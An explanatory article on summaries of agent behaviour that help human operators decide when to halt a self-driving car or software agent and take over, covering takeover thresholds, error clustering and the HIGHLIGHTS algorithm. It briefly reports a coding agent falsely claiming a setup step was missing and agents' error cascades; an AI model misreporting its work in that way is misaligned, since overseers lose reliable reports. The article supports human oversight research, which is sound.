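# Summaries that help people decide when to halt an autonomous agent and take over

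## Halting an agent, taking over, and what a summary tells the operator

An autonomous agent is a system that chooses a sequence of actions by itself, such as a driving program, a robot controller or a language model that operates software tools. The person who supervises it, the operator, can usually halt it and take over the task for a while. To choose the right moments, she needs some idea of what the agent is about to do and whether it will do it well. Since about 2018, researchers have tried to give her this information in a summary, which is a few selected examples of the agent's behaviour or a short text about it.

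Suppose a car drives itself on a four-lane highway. It drives well in three lanes, but in the leftmost lane it only speeds up, whatever is in front of it. The person behind the wheel can take control at any time, but nobody has told her about the leftmost lane. In *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, Menkes, Hallak and colleagues (2025) built almost exactly this car in a simulator and used it to test summaries on people.

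The operator of a self-driving car can make two mistakes. The first is to leave a bad agent running. Suppose the car pulls into the left lane to pass a van and accelerates towards a slow lorry. She has just watched twenty minutes of competent driving, so she does not intervene before it is too late to brake. The second mistake is to take over when the agent is about to act correctly. Suppose the car is in the second lane, closing on a van, and is about to change lanes properly, as it always does there. If she grabs the wheel, nothing terrible follows, but she gains nothing from the effort, and if she does this all afternoon she loses the benefit of having a self-driving car.

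People sometimes fail to take over when they should, and sometimes take over unnecessarily. *Evaluation of a semi-autonomous attentive listening system with takeover prompting* (2024) describes pilot tests in which remote operators listened to a machine holding a conversation, with instructions to step in when they felt it was breaking down. Nearly half never stepped in, even through long silences. One suspected reason is that interrupting a conversation is rude. A summary would not help an operator who sees the failure but is too polite to act. In *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) asked people about a program that plays the video game Pong. Almost half of the participants who had seen the program make the right move in similar situations still chose to take control. The operator's goal is appropriate trust, which means relying on the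 agent where it is competent and not where it is incompetent.

The same decision arises outside highway driving. Menkes and colleagues mention healthcare and factory robots that get stuck. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, add data centre cooling systems, which need constant monitoring and rare but important human takeovers. Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2019), in *Summarizing agent strategies*, discuss surgeons working alongside a robot, clinicians using a treatment program and rescue teams sending machines into collapsed buildings.

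With software agents, halting and taking over are often separate controls. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) looked at 22 such systems in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*. They distinguished interruption, where the user pauses or stops the agent, from takeover, where the user works directly in the agent's environment, such as its web browser. Stopping can also be complicated because the agent may be halfway through an action. Designers have to decide whether it aborts at once or finishes the step, and how the user can undo what it did just before stopping.

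### The example in the terms of reinforcement learning

Most research on summaries is about agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical scores. A few reinforcement learning terms come up often, and they can all be explained with the car example.

The *state* is the agent's representation of the situation at one instant, including the car's lane and speed and the positions of nearby vehicles. An *action* is what the agent does next. Farama Foundation documentation lists five actions for the simulator behind the example: change lane left, change lane right, go faster, go slower, or do nothing. The *reward* is the score the agent then receives. According to the Farama Foundation's *Highway* page, the aim is to drive fast without colliding. In the default settings, a collision scores −1 and driving on the right earns a bonus of 0.1.

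A *policy* is the rule that maps each state to an action. The example car's policy has two parts, one for the three good lanes and one for the bad lane. The operator can't read this policy, because the part for the good lanes is a neural network and the switch between the parts is hidden from her. But she can see a *trajectory*, which is a sequence of states and the actions taken in them. For example, the car is in the second lane with a van ahead and changes left, then is in the left lane with a lorry ahead and speeds up. A video clip of the car driving shows a trajectory.

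The last term needs more care. The *Q-value* of an action in a given state is the total future reward to expect if the agent takes that action now and follows its policy from then on. In symbols, for a policy π, a state s and an action a:

Q^π(s, a) = E[ R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + … ], starting in s, taking a first, then following π

Here E is the average over all possible outcomes, and R₁, R₂, … are the rewards at successive steps. The discount factor γ is normally below 1, so later rewards count for less.

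When the car is in the left lane, some way behind the lorry, changing right might have a Q-value of 6 (the numbers here are invented), because the car then returns to a lane where it drives well. Going faster might have a Q-value of −1, and going slower might be only slightly better, at −0.9. This is because the definition of a Q-value assumes that the same policy goes on driving, and this policy will speed up again at the very next step, so braking once only postpones the crash. A state like this, in which a few actions are much better than the rest, is a *critical state*. If the car were in the second lane on an empty road, the state would not be critical, because the choice would make little difference and all the actions might have Q-values within a few tenths of each other.

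The operator wants to know in which critical states the policy picks a bad action, and she has to find out without access to the policy.

### Performance figures, policy summaries and run summaries

People usually get a performance figure. Huang and colleagues give the example of a passenger who hears that a car has driven more than a million miles without causing an accident, and in their Pong study one group learned only that "this policy wins in 95% of cases". Such a figure helps someone decide whether to buy the car, but is much less useful for deciding whether to take over from it. Suppose the example car spends one minute in twenty in the left lane and gets into trouble in half of those minutes. Then 97.5% of all its minutes are fine, but the rate is 100% in the other three lanes and 50% in the left lane. An operator who relies on the average will trust the car slightly too little most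 of the time and far too much in the left lane, where taking over matters most.

Policies with similar crash rates can still have different faults. Huang and colleagues trained two driving policies, one of which crashed on average once every 700 time steps and the other once every 640. The second policy failed in a few simple traffic situations that the first had learned to handle, and a passenger would need to know which situations those were.

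A *policy summary* is a small set of examples, or a short text, showing how the agent generally behaves. The operator studies it before she starts supervising. For a self-driving car, it might consist of five clips, one of which shows the car entering the left lane and accelerating towards the vehicle in front. The operator then knows to expect trouble if the car goes left, and she can put her hands on the wheel when the left indicator comes on.

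There is still a lot she can't learn from the clips. She has to judge from the road whether the car will go left in the next minute. A summary made last month won't show a fault that arose today, such as mud on a camera. She also has to generalise correctly. If the vehicle in the clip was a lorry, she may well conclude wrongly that the car can't cope with lorries, and then take over needlessly in the other three lanes, where it drives well. She may also be slow to suspect that the summary leaves something out. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, asked people to pick the better of two game-playing agents. In one comparison, their selected clips led to clearly better choices than random clips did, but didn't make people any more confident. Amir and Amir guess that viewers of a short summary think it sufficient because they don't know what it omits.

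Operators of software agents are usually given a *run summary*, a condensed account of what the agent has done on one particular task. It is drawn from a *trace*, the step-by-step record of the agent's actions and stated reasons. (Some authors use "trace" more broadly, for everything the interface shows about the agent's progress, including summaries.) In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) point out that a user has to find an error before she can take control to correct it. If an agent buying museum tickets has chosen the wrong day, being able to take over the browser doesn't help her until she notices the mistake. They also explain that condensing a trace is difficult because a list of steps detailed enough to expose the error is exhausting to read, while a summary of the overall process can hide it.

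For the car, a run summary might read "entered the left lane twice in the last ten minutes and closed on the vehicle ahead both times". That is an excellent warning, but the summary would contain nothing about the flaw if the car had not been in the left lane today.

Some evidence suggests that the record of an agent's run helps predict its later failures. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) starts with a coding agent that tried to read a script from the wrong location, although an earlier search had found the right one. The agent later reported that a setup step was missing when the file it had inspected contained it. A supervisor who sees the failed read has to decide whether to take over, check more closely, or leave the agent alone. To test whether early errors help predict later ones, Yan and colleagues compared statistical models that were given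 a run's earlier incidents with matched models that were not. One of their two datasets contains 9,017 decisions by agents on multi-step tasks, of which 270 were failures. On that dataset, the models given earlier incidents predicted failures better, by about 4 units of log-likelihood (the standard score for probabilistic forecasts) per thousand decisions. This is a small gain per failure, since about thirty in every thousand decisions were failures, but the 90% interval excludes zero. Yan and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. Their models also used every recorded incident, whereas an operator who reads a summary has only the incidents it includes.

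### Why the operator studies the agent beforehand

Explaining each action as it happens is an alternative to a summary, but it may take too long when an operator must decide quickly. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, sorts the field's methods by what they explain: a whole policy, one sequence of interactions, or a single action. Methods for single actions are common, and one colours the parts of the image that the agent is attending to. A driver who looks at such a picture for two seconds at 30 metres per second travels 60 metres, and she still has to work out what the picture implies and decide. For this reason, Menkes and colleagues doubt that explaining every state in real time is feasible when someone must decide immediately whether to intervene. They give the explanation before the car sets off instead.

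Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne use a treatment program to illustrate how a summary differs from an explanation of a single decision. An explanation gives the reasons why the program prescribed a particular drug to a particular patient. A summary shows a range of patients and the treatment the program would choose for each, so a doctor can anticipate what it would choose for the next patient. Anyone who has to halt an agent before it errs needs to be able to anticipate its actions in this way.

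With many software agents, the operator has time to read an account of the run itself, which isn't practical for a driver taking over at highway speed. Eight of the twelve participants in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues said they wanted to leave the agent running, do something else, and come back to review its work.

Amir and Amir give two reasons against having the operator just watch the car drive for a while. Much of what an agent does is dull (their example is a self-driving car stuck in traffic for an hour), and people watching a long recording give up early or stop paying attention, possibly just before the part that matters. Randomly chosen clips take less time to watch but can still miss rare behavior. If the example car spends one minute in twenty in the left lane, there is about a 77% chance (0.95⁵) that five randomly chosen moments will all miss that lane.

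Footage of an agent's first moments can mislead viewers about its skill. In one condition of their experiment, Amir and Amir showed people the first stretches of play by agents in a Pac-Man game, which is what someone would see by watching from the start until time ran out. These clips were especially misleading for the pair of agents that differed most in skill, probably because the best agent took more risks early on and viewers saw this as recklessness.

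One merit of unselected footage is that it shows each situation about as often as it occurs. Selecting clips removes that information, so an operator who has watched five near-collisions may well believe that the car is always about to crash. Amir and Amir therefore want summaries to convey how likely each situation is.

### From strategy summarization to the takeover decision

Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne named the idea in *Agent Strategy Summarization* (2018), which posed it as a research challenge at a conference on autonomous agents. They called for descriptions, given in advance, of what an agent is likely to do, based on its behaviour in carefully selected situations. Existing methods mostly explained a decision after the fact. Their longer 2019 article divides the work into three parts: selecting the situations, representing them in terms a person understands, and designing an interface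 for exploring them. Amir and Amir presented a first algorithm at the same conference and compared its output to the highlight reels that sports scouts prepare.

Early studies mainly tested summaries by asking people to choose between agents, and supervision was one of several uses. An early study by Huang and colleagues asked people directly when they would take control. In a survey of literature up to 2024, Saulières counted 29 works that summarize policies, 13 of them with sequences of behaviour and 8 with critical states.

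The model of an operator who can stop the agent comes from separate work by Tennenholtz and colleagues. They imagined an observer who keeps a running tally of the agent's bad behaviour and grows more likely to end the run as the tally rises. Their agent learns from the interruptions what the observer dislikes, and adapts. Menkes and colleagues instead hold the agent fixed, as it would be for someone who has bought a self-driving car and can't retrain it, and try to improve the operator's understanding. They study which trajectories to show her so that her later takeovers are beneficial, when each takeover carries a fixed penalty and commits her to driving for a set number of steps. *Trust me on this* (2024), the first version of their 2025 paper, appeared at two workshops of a machine-learning conference.

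## When taking over is worth its cost

Tennenholtz et al. and Menkes et al. both call their model a Termination Markov Decision Process. A Markov decision process, the usual mathematical setting for reinforcement learning, consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, which depend only on the current state and action. Both groups add a person who can stop the agent, but they ask different questions about her.

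### An observer who loses patience

In the 2022 model by Tennenholtz and colleagues, the observer attaches a cost to each action in each state. The agent can't see these costs. At every step the observer may end the run, with a probability that grows with the total:

P(stop at step t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(Cₜ − b))

Here Cₜ is the sum of the costs so far, and the constant b sets how patient the observer is. If b is 4 (an invented value), the chance of a stop at each step is about 2% when the total cost is 0, 50% when it is 4, and 88% when it is 6. Costs can also be negative, so a stretch of good driving lowers the chance of a stop. In the group's driving experiments, only the last 30 decisions count, which mimics a passenger who forgets old mistakes.

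In the setup Tennenholtz and colleagues study, the run ends when an observer stops the agent. No one takes over, and the agent earns no further reward. In one experiment, five people marked where they would stop a simulated car because of "continual discomfort", and the researchers used these 512 stops to build an artificial observer. Under this observer, an agent trained without using the stops earned an average reward of 4.9, while the best version of their method, which learns from the stops, earned 11.8.

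This model describes when people stop an agent, which may be a bad decision. Sharp but safe lane changes could use up a nervous passenger's patience as fast as real danger would. The total also reflects what the car has already done, but the benefit of taking over depends on what the car is about to do. After twenty minutes of competent driving in the good lanes, the total for the example car is close to zero, so the observer is least likely to stop the car just as it moves into the left lane.

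### A fixed agent, a takeover cost and a horizon

In Menkes and colleagues' setup, a person sees the current state at each step and can either let the agent act or take over. If she takes over, she incurs the takeover cost c and follows her own policy for h steps, the takeover horizon, before the agent resumes.

Both policies stay fixed, and neither has to be perfect. The agent may have learned in a simulator that differs from the real road, and the human may see only part of the situation. Menkes and colleagues also allow each policy to be optimal for a different reward, because the designers failed to specify what the human wants. In that case, an "error" is whatever the operator would count as one.

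They leave the details of the best stopping rule to future work, but they point out that a takeover can count as an *option*, a course of action lasting several steps that standard methods evaluate as if it were a single action. The rule follows from this. Let W(s) be the greatest total reward that the operator and agent can expect from state s if she makes every later stopping decision well. She then compares two values:

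Continue(s) = E[ R₁ + γW(s₁) ], where the agent takes the next step

Takeover(s) = E[ R₁ + γR₂ + … + γʰ⁻¹Rₕ + γʰW(sₕ) ] − c, where the human takes the next h steps

She should take over when the second value is larger than the first, and W(s) is the larger of the two. Since W appears on both sides of the equations, a computer solves them by guessing W, calculating both values for every state, setting W to the larger one, and repeating until W barely changes.

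The first formula contains W(s₁), so the value of letting the agent continue includes the option to take over one step later. If there is still plenty of room to brake, the operator loses nothing by waiting to see whether the lorry moves over. The second formula contains W(sₕ), the value of the state in which she hands the car back. If she brakes behind the lorry and returns control while the car is still in the left lane, she will soon have to take over again and incur c a second time.

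The Q-values invented earlier for the left lane show why the horizon matters. Changing right had a Q-value of 6, slowing down −0.9 and speeding up −1, all assuming the agent keeps driving afterwards. If the operator takes over for one step, changes right and hands back control, she gains 6 − (−1) − c, or 7 − c, which is positive for any c below 7. If a van alongside stops her from moving right, she can only brake in that one step, which gains 0.1 before subtracting c. With a horizon of ten steps, she could brake, wait for the van to pass, and then change lanes.

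A single longer takeover can also deal with several dangers, but the operator then has to drive through the quiet stretches between them. *AURA* (2026), a study of shared control for navigation in cities, replayed 29 scenarios in simulation, assuming that each takeover lasted one, two or three seconds. Longer takeovers were less frequent, because moments that would have triggered a new one fell inside one already under way, but the total time under human control went up.

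In the model of Menkes and colleagues, the cost c is a single number. *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans* (Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues, 2020) splits it into a cost for each step under human control and a cost for each switch. If each step of human driving costs 0.3 and each switch costs 1, a ten-step takeover costs 5, which is 3 for the driving plus 2 for switching control to the human and back.

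In the system of Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues, an algorithm decides whether the human or the machine drives. If it starts without knowing how they behave, it counts how often each takes each action in each state. It then plans as if both behave as favourably as the counts allow, so it tries options on which it has little data. Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues prove that its average shortfall against the best switching rule shrinks towards zero as it gains experience. With the example car, though, the algorithm would have to let the machine drive in the left lane until it had counted enough collisions, whereas a summary can warn the operator before her first trip.

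### From values to a threshold

Nobody can calculate these values in their head while travelling at 30 metres per second, but under some simplifying assumptions the comparison reduces to one number.

Suppose that each encounter with another vehicle is a separate decision and that a takeover lasts long enough to get past the danger. Suppose also that the operator is faultless and that, apart from the takeover cost, ordinary driving is worth the same whoever does it. Let p be the probability that the agent will make an error in this encounter, and let L be the loss from such an error. If she leaves the agent running, she expects to lose pL. If she takes over, she loses c for certain. So she should take over when

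pL > c, or equivalently p > c/L

If a crash is twenty times as bad as a takeover, the person supervising the agent should take over whenever the chance of a crash is above 5%. This can be a good rule even if nineteen out of twenty takeovers turn out to be unnecessary.

Weather forecasters use the same arithmetic to decide whether a warning justifies a precaution. *Cost/loss model and the relative value*, a page from the Australian weather research centre CAWCR, describes a choice in which acting costs C whether or not the bad weather comes, and not acting leads to a loss of L if it does.

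Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, also used expected values to decide whether a person or a machine should detect failures. Their criterion requires the rates of misses and false alarms for both, the prior probability of a failure, and how much good or harm right and wrong decisions do. A designer can make that choice once, using available data, but an operator has to judge p again in every encounter.

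### When the operator makes mistakes too

Few operators are faultless. Suppose the operator makes an equally costly error in a fraction q of her takeovers. A takeover then costs her c + qL on average, and the condition becomes

p > c/L + q

With c/L at 5%, an operator who errs in 2% of takeovers should wait until the agent's chance of error is above 7%.

*Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) derives this rule for a person who either accepts an AI system's recommendation or solves the task herself. In its notation, a correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one loses β. Solving the task herself subtracts λ for her effort, and she gets it right with probability a. She should accept the recommendation when the system's confidence is at least a − λ/(1 + β). A wrong decision leaves her 1 + β worse off than a right one, so 1 + β corresponds to L, λ to c and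 1 − a to q. The main experiments set λ to 0.5, β to 1 and a to 1, so she should do the work herself when the system has more than a 25% chance of being wrong.

Bansal and colleagues assume that every recommendation comes with an accurate confidence figure. The driver of the example car gets no such figure, so she has to estimate p from the traffic in front of her and whatever she has learned about the car.

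An operator can also do damage in encounters that the agent would have handled well. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, measured this effect for interventions in software agents. Let r be the fraction of failures that intervening turns into successes, and d the fraction of successes that it turns into failures. If only the success rate matters, intervening helps when pr > (1 − p)d, which gives p > d/(r + d). Adding a takeover cost and a loss per failure gives a more general threshold:

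p > (c/L + d) / (r + d)

A faultless operator has r = 1 and d = 0, so the threshold is again c/L. An operator who makes mistakes in a fraction q of takeovers, regardless of what the agent would have done, has r = 1 − q and d = q, which raises the threshold to c/L + q. If an operator rescues 80% of the encounters that would have gone wrong (r = 0.8) and spoils 3% of the others (d = 0.03), a threshold that would be 5% for a faultless operator rises to 9.6%.

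In the experiments by Vasudev and colleagues, a second language model, the critic, watched the agent. When it predicted failure, it either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. The critic predicted well, scoring a failing case as riskier than a succeeding one about 94% of the time. Yet one agent's success rate on a question-answering test fell from 64% to below 39% under every version of the intervention. A different agent failed about 89% of the time in a pilot on simulated household tasks. With r at about 12% and d at about 56%, the threshold was a failure rate of 82%, so intervention looked worthwhile. In the full test, the best version raised the success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%.

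No person took part in these experiments, and each agent continued on its own after a correction, so the rates don't apply when a person takes over. But the experiments do show that intervening can do more harm than good even when the predictions of failure are accurate.

### What it is worth to know about the left lane

The threshold can be used to calculate a summary's value, as the example car shows with new numbers. An encounter occurs whenever the car closes on another vehicle, and a quarter of encounters happen in the left lane. The car speeds up in all left-lane encounters and crashes in 16% of them. In the other 84%, the vehicle ahead pulls away or moves over in time. The car makes no errors in other lanes. A crash costs 100, a takeover costs 5, and the operator makes no mistakes, so the threshold is 5%.

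An operator who has only a performance figure knows that the car crashes in 4% of encounters (0.25 × 0.16). Since 4% is below the threshold, she never takes over, and she loses 4 per encounter on average (0.04 × 100). Given what she knows, this is the right decision, because she would lose 5 per encounter if she took over every time.

Another operator has learned from a summary that the errors all happen in the left lane. She therefore puts the chance of a crash at 16% in that lane and zero elsewhere. She takes over in every left-lane encounter and no others, so her average loss is 1.25 per encounter (0.25 × 5). That is more than two thirds lower with the same car.

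Most of her takeovers are still unnecessary, since 84% of left-lane encounters would have ended well. An operator who could foresee every crash would take over in only 4% of encounters, at a cost of 0.2. A more detailed summary would bring her closer to that result. Suppose crashes happen only when the vehicle ahead is travelling below a certain speed, as it is in 40% of left-lane encounters. If she learns this from the clips as well, she takes over in 10% of all encounters, and her cost is 0.5.

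A summary can also do harm if she draws the wrong conclusion from it, such as that the car can't cope with lorries. Suppose lorries make up a fifth of the encounters in every lane, and the car handles them as well as it handles anything else. Taking over for every lorry costs her an average of 1 per encounter and prevents only a fifth of the crashes. The remaining crashes cost 3.2, bringing the total to 4.2, which is slightly worse than with no summary.

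The benefit also depends on the takeover cost, as this table shows for the same car. The last three columns give average amounts per encounter.

| Takeover cost c | Threshold | Loss if she knows only the 4% average | Loss if she knows about the left lane | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1 (always takes over) | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 4% | 4 (either choice costs the same) | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 5% | 4 (never takes over) | 1.25 | 2.75 |
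| 10 | 10% | 4 (never takes over) | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 20% | 4 (never takes over) | 4 (never takes over) | 0 |

When taking over is a small burden relative to the harm from an error (low c/L), an operator who knows only the average error rate takes over all the time, and the summary helps by showing her where she can leave the car alone. When the burden is moderate, the summary shows her where to step in. When it is very large, even the left lane's error rate is too low to justify a takeover, so the summary doesn't change what she does. The benefit is largest when c/L equals the average error rate. CAWCR gives the same result for the relative value of weather forecasts.

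The example also shows why a lower error rate doesn't always make a better partner, which is Bansal and colleagues' main argument. Imagine a second car that crashes in 4% of encounters, with no pattern that anyone could learn. No summary can help its operator, who loses 4 per encounter. A third car crashes in 6% of encounters, always in the left lane. Once its operator knows this, she still loses only 1.25 per encounter.

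### Errors that come in clusters

So far p has depended only on the situation, but it may also depend on how the run has gone. Yan and colleagues model errors as a *Hawkes process*, in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events. In simplified form, the rate of new incidents at time t is

λ(t) = μ + the sum of φ(t − tᵢ) over all earlier incidents

where μ is the baseline rate, tᵢ is the time of an earlier incident, and φ is a function that fades as the incident recedes into the past. The full model distinguishes false claims about the project from invalid actions, and either type can make the other more likely. A coding agent that misreads a failing test, for example, may edit the wrong file, and the output of that edit may then mislead it further.

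With a model like this, the operator's best choice changes during the run even if the task stays the same. Suppose an agent normally errs in 2% of decisions, each incident adds 6 percentage points to that rate, and the increase halves every ten decisions. If the threshold for taking over is 5%, the operator can safely leave the agent alone at first. Just after an incident, the error rate is 8% and the operator should take over. Ten decisions later, it is back to 5%. If a second incident comes five decisions after the first, the error rate rises to about 12% and stays above the threshold for roughly another eighteen decisions.

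Yan and colleagues used two collections of records to test whether real agents' errors cluster in this way. The first, ODCV-Bench, produced the gain of about 4 units per thousand decisions described earlier (90% interval 1.9 to 7.0). The second, AgentLogs, records coding agents working on GitHub projects. They tested their models on 78 AgentLogs sessions containing 52 incidents. Including the history of incidents improved the log-likelihood by 10.0 for the timing of incidents (3.0 to 17.6) and by 15.3 for timing and type together (6.1 to 25.2). The timing gain is about a fifth of a unit per incident, equivalent to giving each incident a probability about 1.2 times as high.

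That is a real but modest improvement, and some of it could be an artefact. The study used a selection of sessions, the labels are provisional, and the researchers had already tried other versions of their models before settling on the larger test set. The clustering of errors also doesn't prove that one error causes the next, because some sessions may be harder than others in ways the comparison models didn't capture. This distinction matters less to an operator who only wants to know when to step in, because a recent error is a warning either way.

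The results on control come from a simulator built by Yan and colleagues, in which errors lead to more errors and human checking weakens that effect. They trained a program to decide when to switch between human and AI control. When the AI started in control, the program scored −93.6 on their combined measure of quality, risk and cost, compared with −98.1 when the AI stayed in control throughout. When a human started in control, the program scored −94.7, compared with −96.0 when the human stayed in control throughout.

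They also trained a version that saw the number of past incidents but not a fading record of when each had happened. It did worse from both starting points, and from a human start it did worse than permanent human control. If the same is true outside the simulator, a run summary that gives only a count, such as "three errors so far", should also show when the errors happened, because three errors in the last five minutes call for a different response from three errors this morning.

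The share of time under human control depended heavily on the settings. When the AI started in control, the share was 0.9% if errors led to further errors half as strongly as in the standard case, 46% in the standard case, and 74% if they did so one and a half times as strongly. Raising the fixed cost of human control from 0.75 to 1.25 times its standard value cut the share from 76% to 14%. A higher cost for each switch made the program more likely to leave control with whoever had it.

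The model requires the supervisor to notice incidents promptly. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that slow detection could let errors pile up before she reacts, and they leave this for later work. They also exclude emergencies, because the supervisor in their model can choose only the average time until a switch, and the exact moment is random.

### Takeovers that may not happen

The threshold also assumes that an operator who should take over will do so, and that the controls will respond when she does. Neither is certain, as shown by the operators of the listening system who never stepped in.

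Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Flip-Team*, include this uncertainty in a model of a human and a machine that share one goal and pass control back and forth. Let u be the probability that an attempted override succeeds, which may be below 1 because of a slow interface or a system that arbitrates between the two. Let D be the extra cost to be expected if the machine stays in control. The attempt costs c whether or not it works, and saves D with probability u, so it is worthwhile when uD > c, or

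D > c/u

In the driving example, D is pL, so the threshold for p becomes c/(uL). If half of all takeover attempts succeed, the threshold doubles from 5% to 10%. If only 30% succeed, it rises to 16.7%, and trying to take over in the left lane is no longer worthwhile.

A companion paper, *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026), keeps the formula but redefines the probability as the human's propensity to override, which is high in an alert operator and low in a tired or trusting one. The formula fits this meaning less well, because an operator who tries and fails has still made the effort, while one who never tries has made none. If c applies only when the operator acts, the probability cancels out and the threshold becomes D > c.

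The machine can also ask the human to take control. If both agree, the transfer is certain, but the machine's side of the handover adds a cost, k. The human acting alone costs less than an agreed handover when (1 − u)D < k. Acting alone is therefore the best choice only when D lies between c/u and k/(1 − u), and this range exists only if u is at least c/(c + k). With c = 0.3 and k = 0.2, the values in one of their simulations, that minimum is 0.6. If the operator is less dependable than that, the designer should have the machine request the handover or alert her. The theorem in both papers omits the comparison between an agreed handover and leaving the machine in control, so following it leads to some handovers that cost more than they save.

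Banik and Hovakimyan tried the method on a simulated quadrotor that had to descend to a set height. Switching by their rule gave a total cost of 40.5, compared with 43.2 for permanent human control and 45.6 for permanent machine control. A simple rule that called in the human whenever the quadrotor strayed too far from its target gave a total cost of 55.3, higher than permanent control by either. In a lane-keeping simulation in *Flip-Team*, the method reduced the worst-case cost by 19% compared with permanent machine control, but by only about 1% compared with permanent human control. Both simulations modelled the human with equations, and the override probabilities were chosen by hand.

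### What the operator has to know

The operator needs several quantities to follow any of these rules, and a summary of the agent can supply only some of them. The takeover cost and the loss from an error depend on her circumstances. The summary also can't supply her own error rate, which she may well misjudge. She can see the current state of the road herself.

Menkes and colleagues observe that the human usually doesn't know the agent's policy, which makes the standard methods for finding the best stopping rule hard to apply in practice. But she doesn't need to know all of it. In their example, a self-driving car on an open road occasionally changes lanes for no reason. These lane changes may be a large part of what the car does, but with no other vehicles nearby they affect neither safety nor journey time, so knowing about them would never change her decision about whether to take over.

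She only needs to know whether the chance of an error in each situation is above or below c/L. In the left lane, she should take over whether she believes the risk is 16% or 60%. But when the risk is close to the threshold, believing it is 4% rather than 6% changes her decision, so she needs at least a rough idea of how often errors occur. Selected clips don't give her that. If a run of near-collisions in the clips leads her to take over every time, she loses 5 per encounter, compared with 4 for an operator who has seen nothing.

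She also has to recognise the dangerous situation early enough for a takeover to prevent the loss. A clip that begins half a second before the impact shows what the car does wrong, but not what the road looked like while there was still time to brake. Because she hands the car back after h steps, she also needs to know where it drives well, so she can leave it in one of the three good lanes.

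## Choosing moments where the agent's action matters

An hour of driving contains thousands of decisions, but an operator preparing to supervise the car will watch perhaps a minute of it. HIGHLIGHTS, an algorithm Amir and Amir introduced in 2018, selects moments where the agent's next action makes a large difference to its future reward. A typical clip might show the car closing on a lorry rather than cruising along an empty road.

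### The HIGHLIGHTS algorithm

HIGHLIGHTS gives each state an importance score, which is the gap between the best and the worst Q-value among the available actions:

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

The importance is 7 in the left lane behind the lorry, where the invented Q-values were 6, −0.9 and −1. It is a few tenths on the empty road. Amir and Amir give the example of a highway exit, which is important because missing it causes a long delay. Choosing between two city turns is unimportant if both lead to about the same arrival time.

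The algorithm builds the summary while the agent runs in a simulator:

1. At every step it calculates the importance of the current state. It also keeps the last l states in memory.
2. It selects the state if the summary still has fewer than k clips, or if the state is more important than the least important one in the summary. In the second situation, it drops that least important clip.
3. It lets the simulation run on for a few states, then saves the l states in memory as the clip.
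4. It considers no new state until a fixed interval has passed, so that clips don't overlap.
5. It continues in this way through a set number of simulations.

For their Pac-Man summaries, Amir and Amir used five clips of 40 states each (k = 5, l = 40), 50 simulations and an interval of 50 states. Each clip includes 10 states after the important one and 29 before it, which show the operator how the danger developed.

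Step 4 can make the summary miss the most dangerous moment. Suppose the car is closing on the lorry and the importance climbs from 3 to 5 to 7 as the distance shrinks. If the weakest clip in the summary has a score of 2, the algorithm selects the state that scores 3 and then ignores the next 50 states, including the one that scores 7. The clip may end before the car reaches that state, and later clips can easily displace it because its recorded score is only 3. Scoring the whole recording before picking the peaks would avoid the problem. Amir and Amir say that their algorithm is easy to adapt to work after the run, but they chose to select clips during the run because this takes less time and memory.

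The basic algorithm also tends to choose similar clips. Suppose approaching a slow vehicle scores 9 in the second lane and 7 in the left lane. Fifty simulations contain many approaches in the second lane, so all five clips may show those, and the operator would never see the car fail in the left lane.

A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV (for diversity) changes the comparison in step 2. It finds the clip in the summary whose important state is most similar to the new state, and replaces that clip if the new state is more important. A new approach in the second lane then replaces an older one in that lane, and a left-lane clip already in the summary stays despite its lower score.

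This works only if the measure of similarity separates the two situations. Amir and Amir suggest describing each state by a list of numbers and taking the ordinary geometric distance between the lists. If the list for the car contains twenty distances and speeds but only one number for the lane, two approaches in different lanes may look almost identical, and the left-lane clip may be dropped from the summary. The variant can also keep a dull clip. If the first clip shows an empty road, it stays until the car reaches a more important state whose closest match in the summary is that clip.

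Researchers still use HIGHLIGHTS as a baseline. *From Actions to Words* (2025), for example, compares HIGHLIGHTS clips with text summaries of policies from a newer technique.

### Two definitions of a critical state

Huang and colleagues, working at about the same time, defined critical states in two ways. One definition uses only the policy. Many policies choose actions at random with certain probabilities, and a state is critical if those probabilities are concentrated on a few actions. The measure of concentration is the entropy

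H(s) = − Σₐ π(a|s) ln π(a|s)

where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. The state is critical if H(s) is below a threshold t. With five actions, a policy that picks each with equal probability has an entropy of about 1.61, while one that brakes 96% of the time and does each of the other four things 1% of the time has an entropy of about 0.22.

The other definition uses Q-values. A state is critical if

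maxₐ Q(s, a) − (1/|A|) Σₐ Q(s, a) > t

where |A| is the number of actions. The left side is the best Q-value minus the average one, which is what the agent should expect to lose by acting at random for one step instead of doing the best thing.

The entropy definition depends on how the agent learned. Ordinary training rewards only a high score, so a policy may end up with a fixed choice in every state, even on an empty road, and then every state counts as critical. Huang and colleagues used Soft Actor-Critic, a training method that also rewards the policy for acting randomly, so the policy varies its actions except in states where the choice strongly affects the score.

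Even so, they found the Q-value definition more reliable, because a policy can learn to collect the bonus for randomness without varying its behaviour. Suppose the simulator caps steering commands at a certain angle. All commands beyond that angle turn the car equally sharply, so the policy can choose among them at random and have high entropy even though the car makes the same turn every time.

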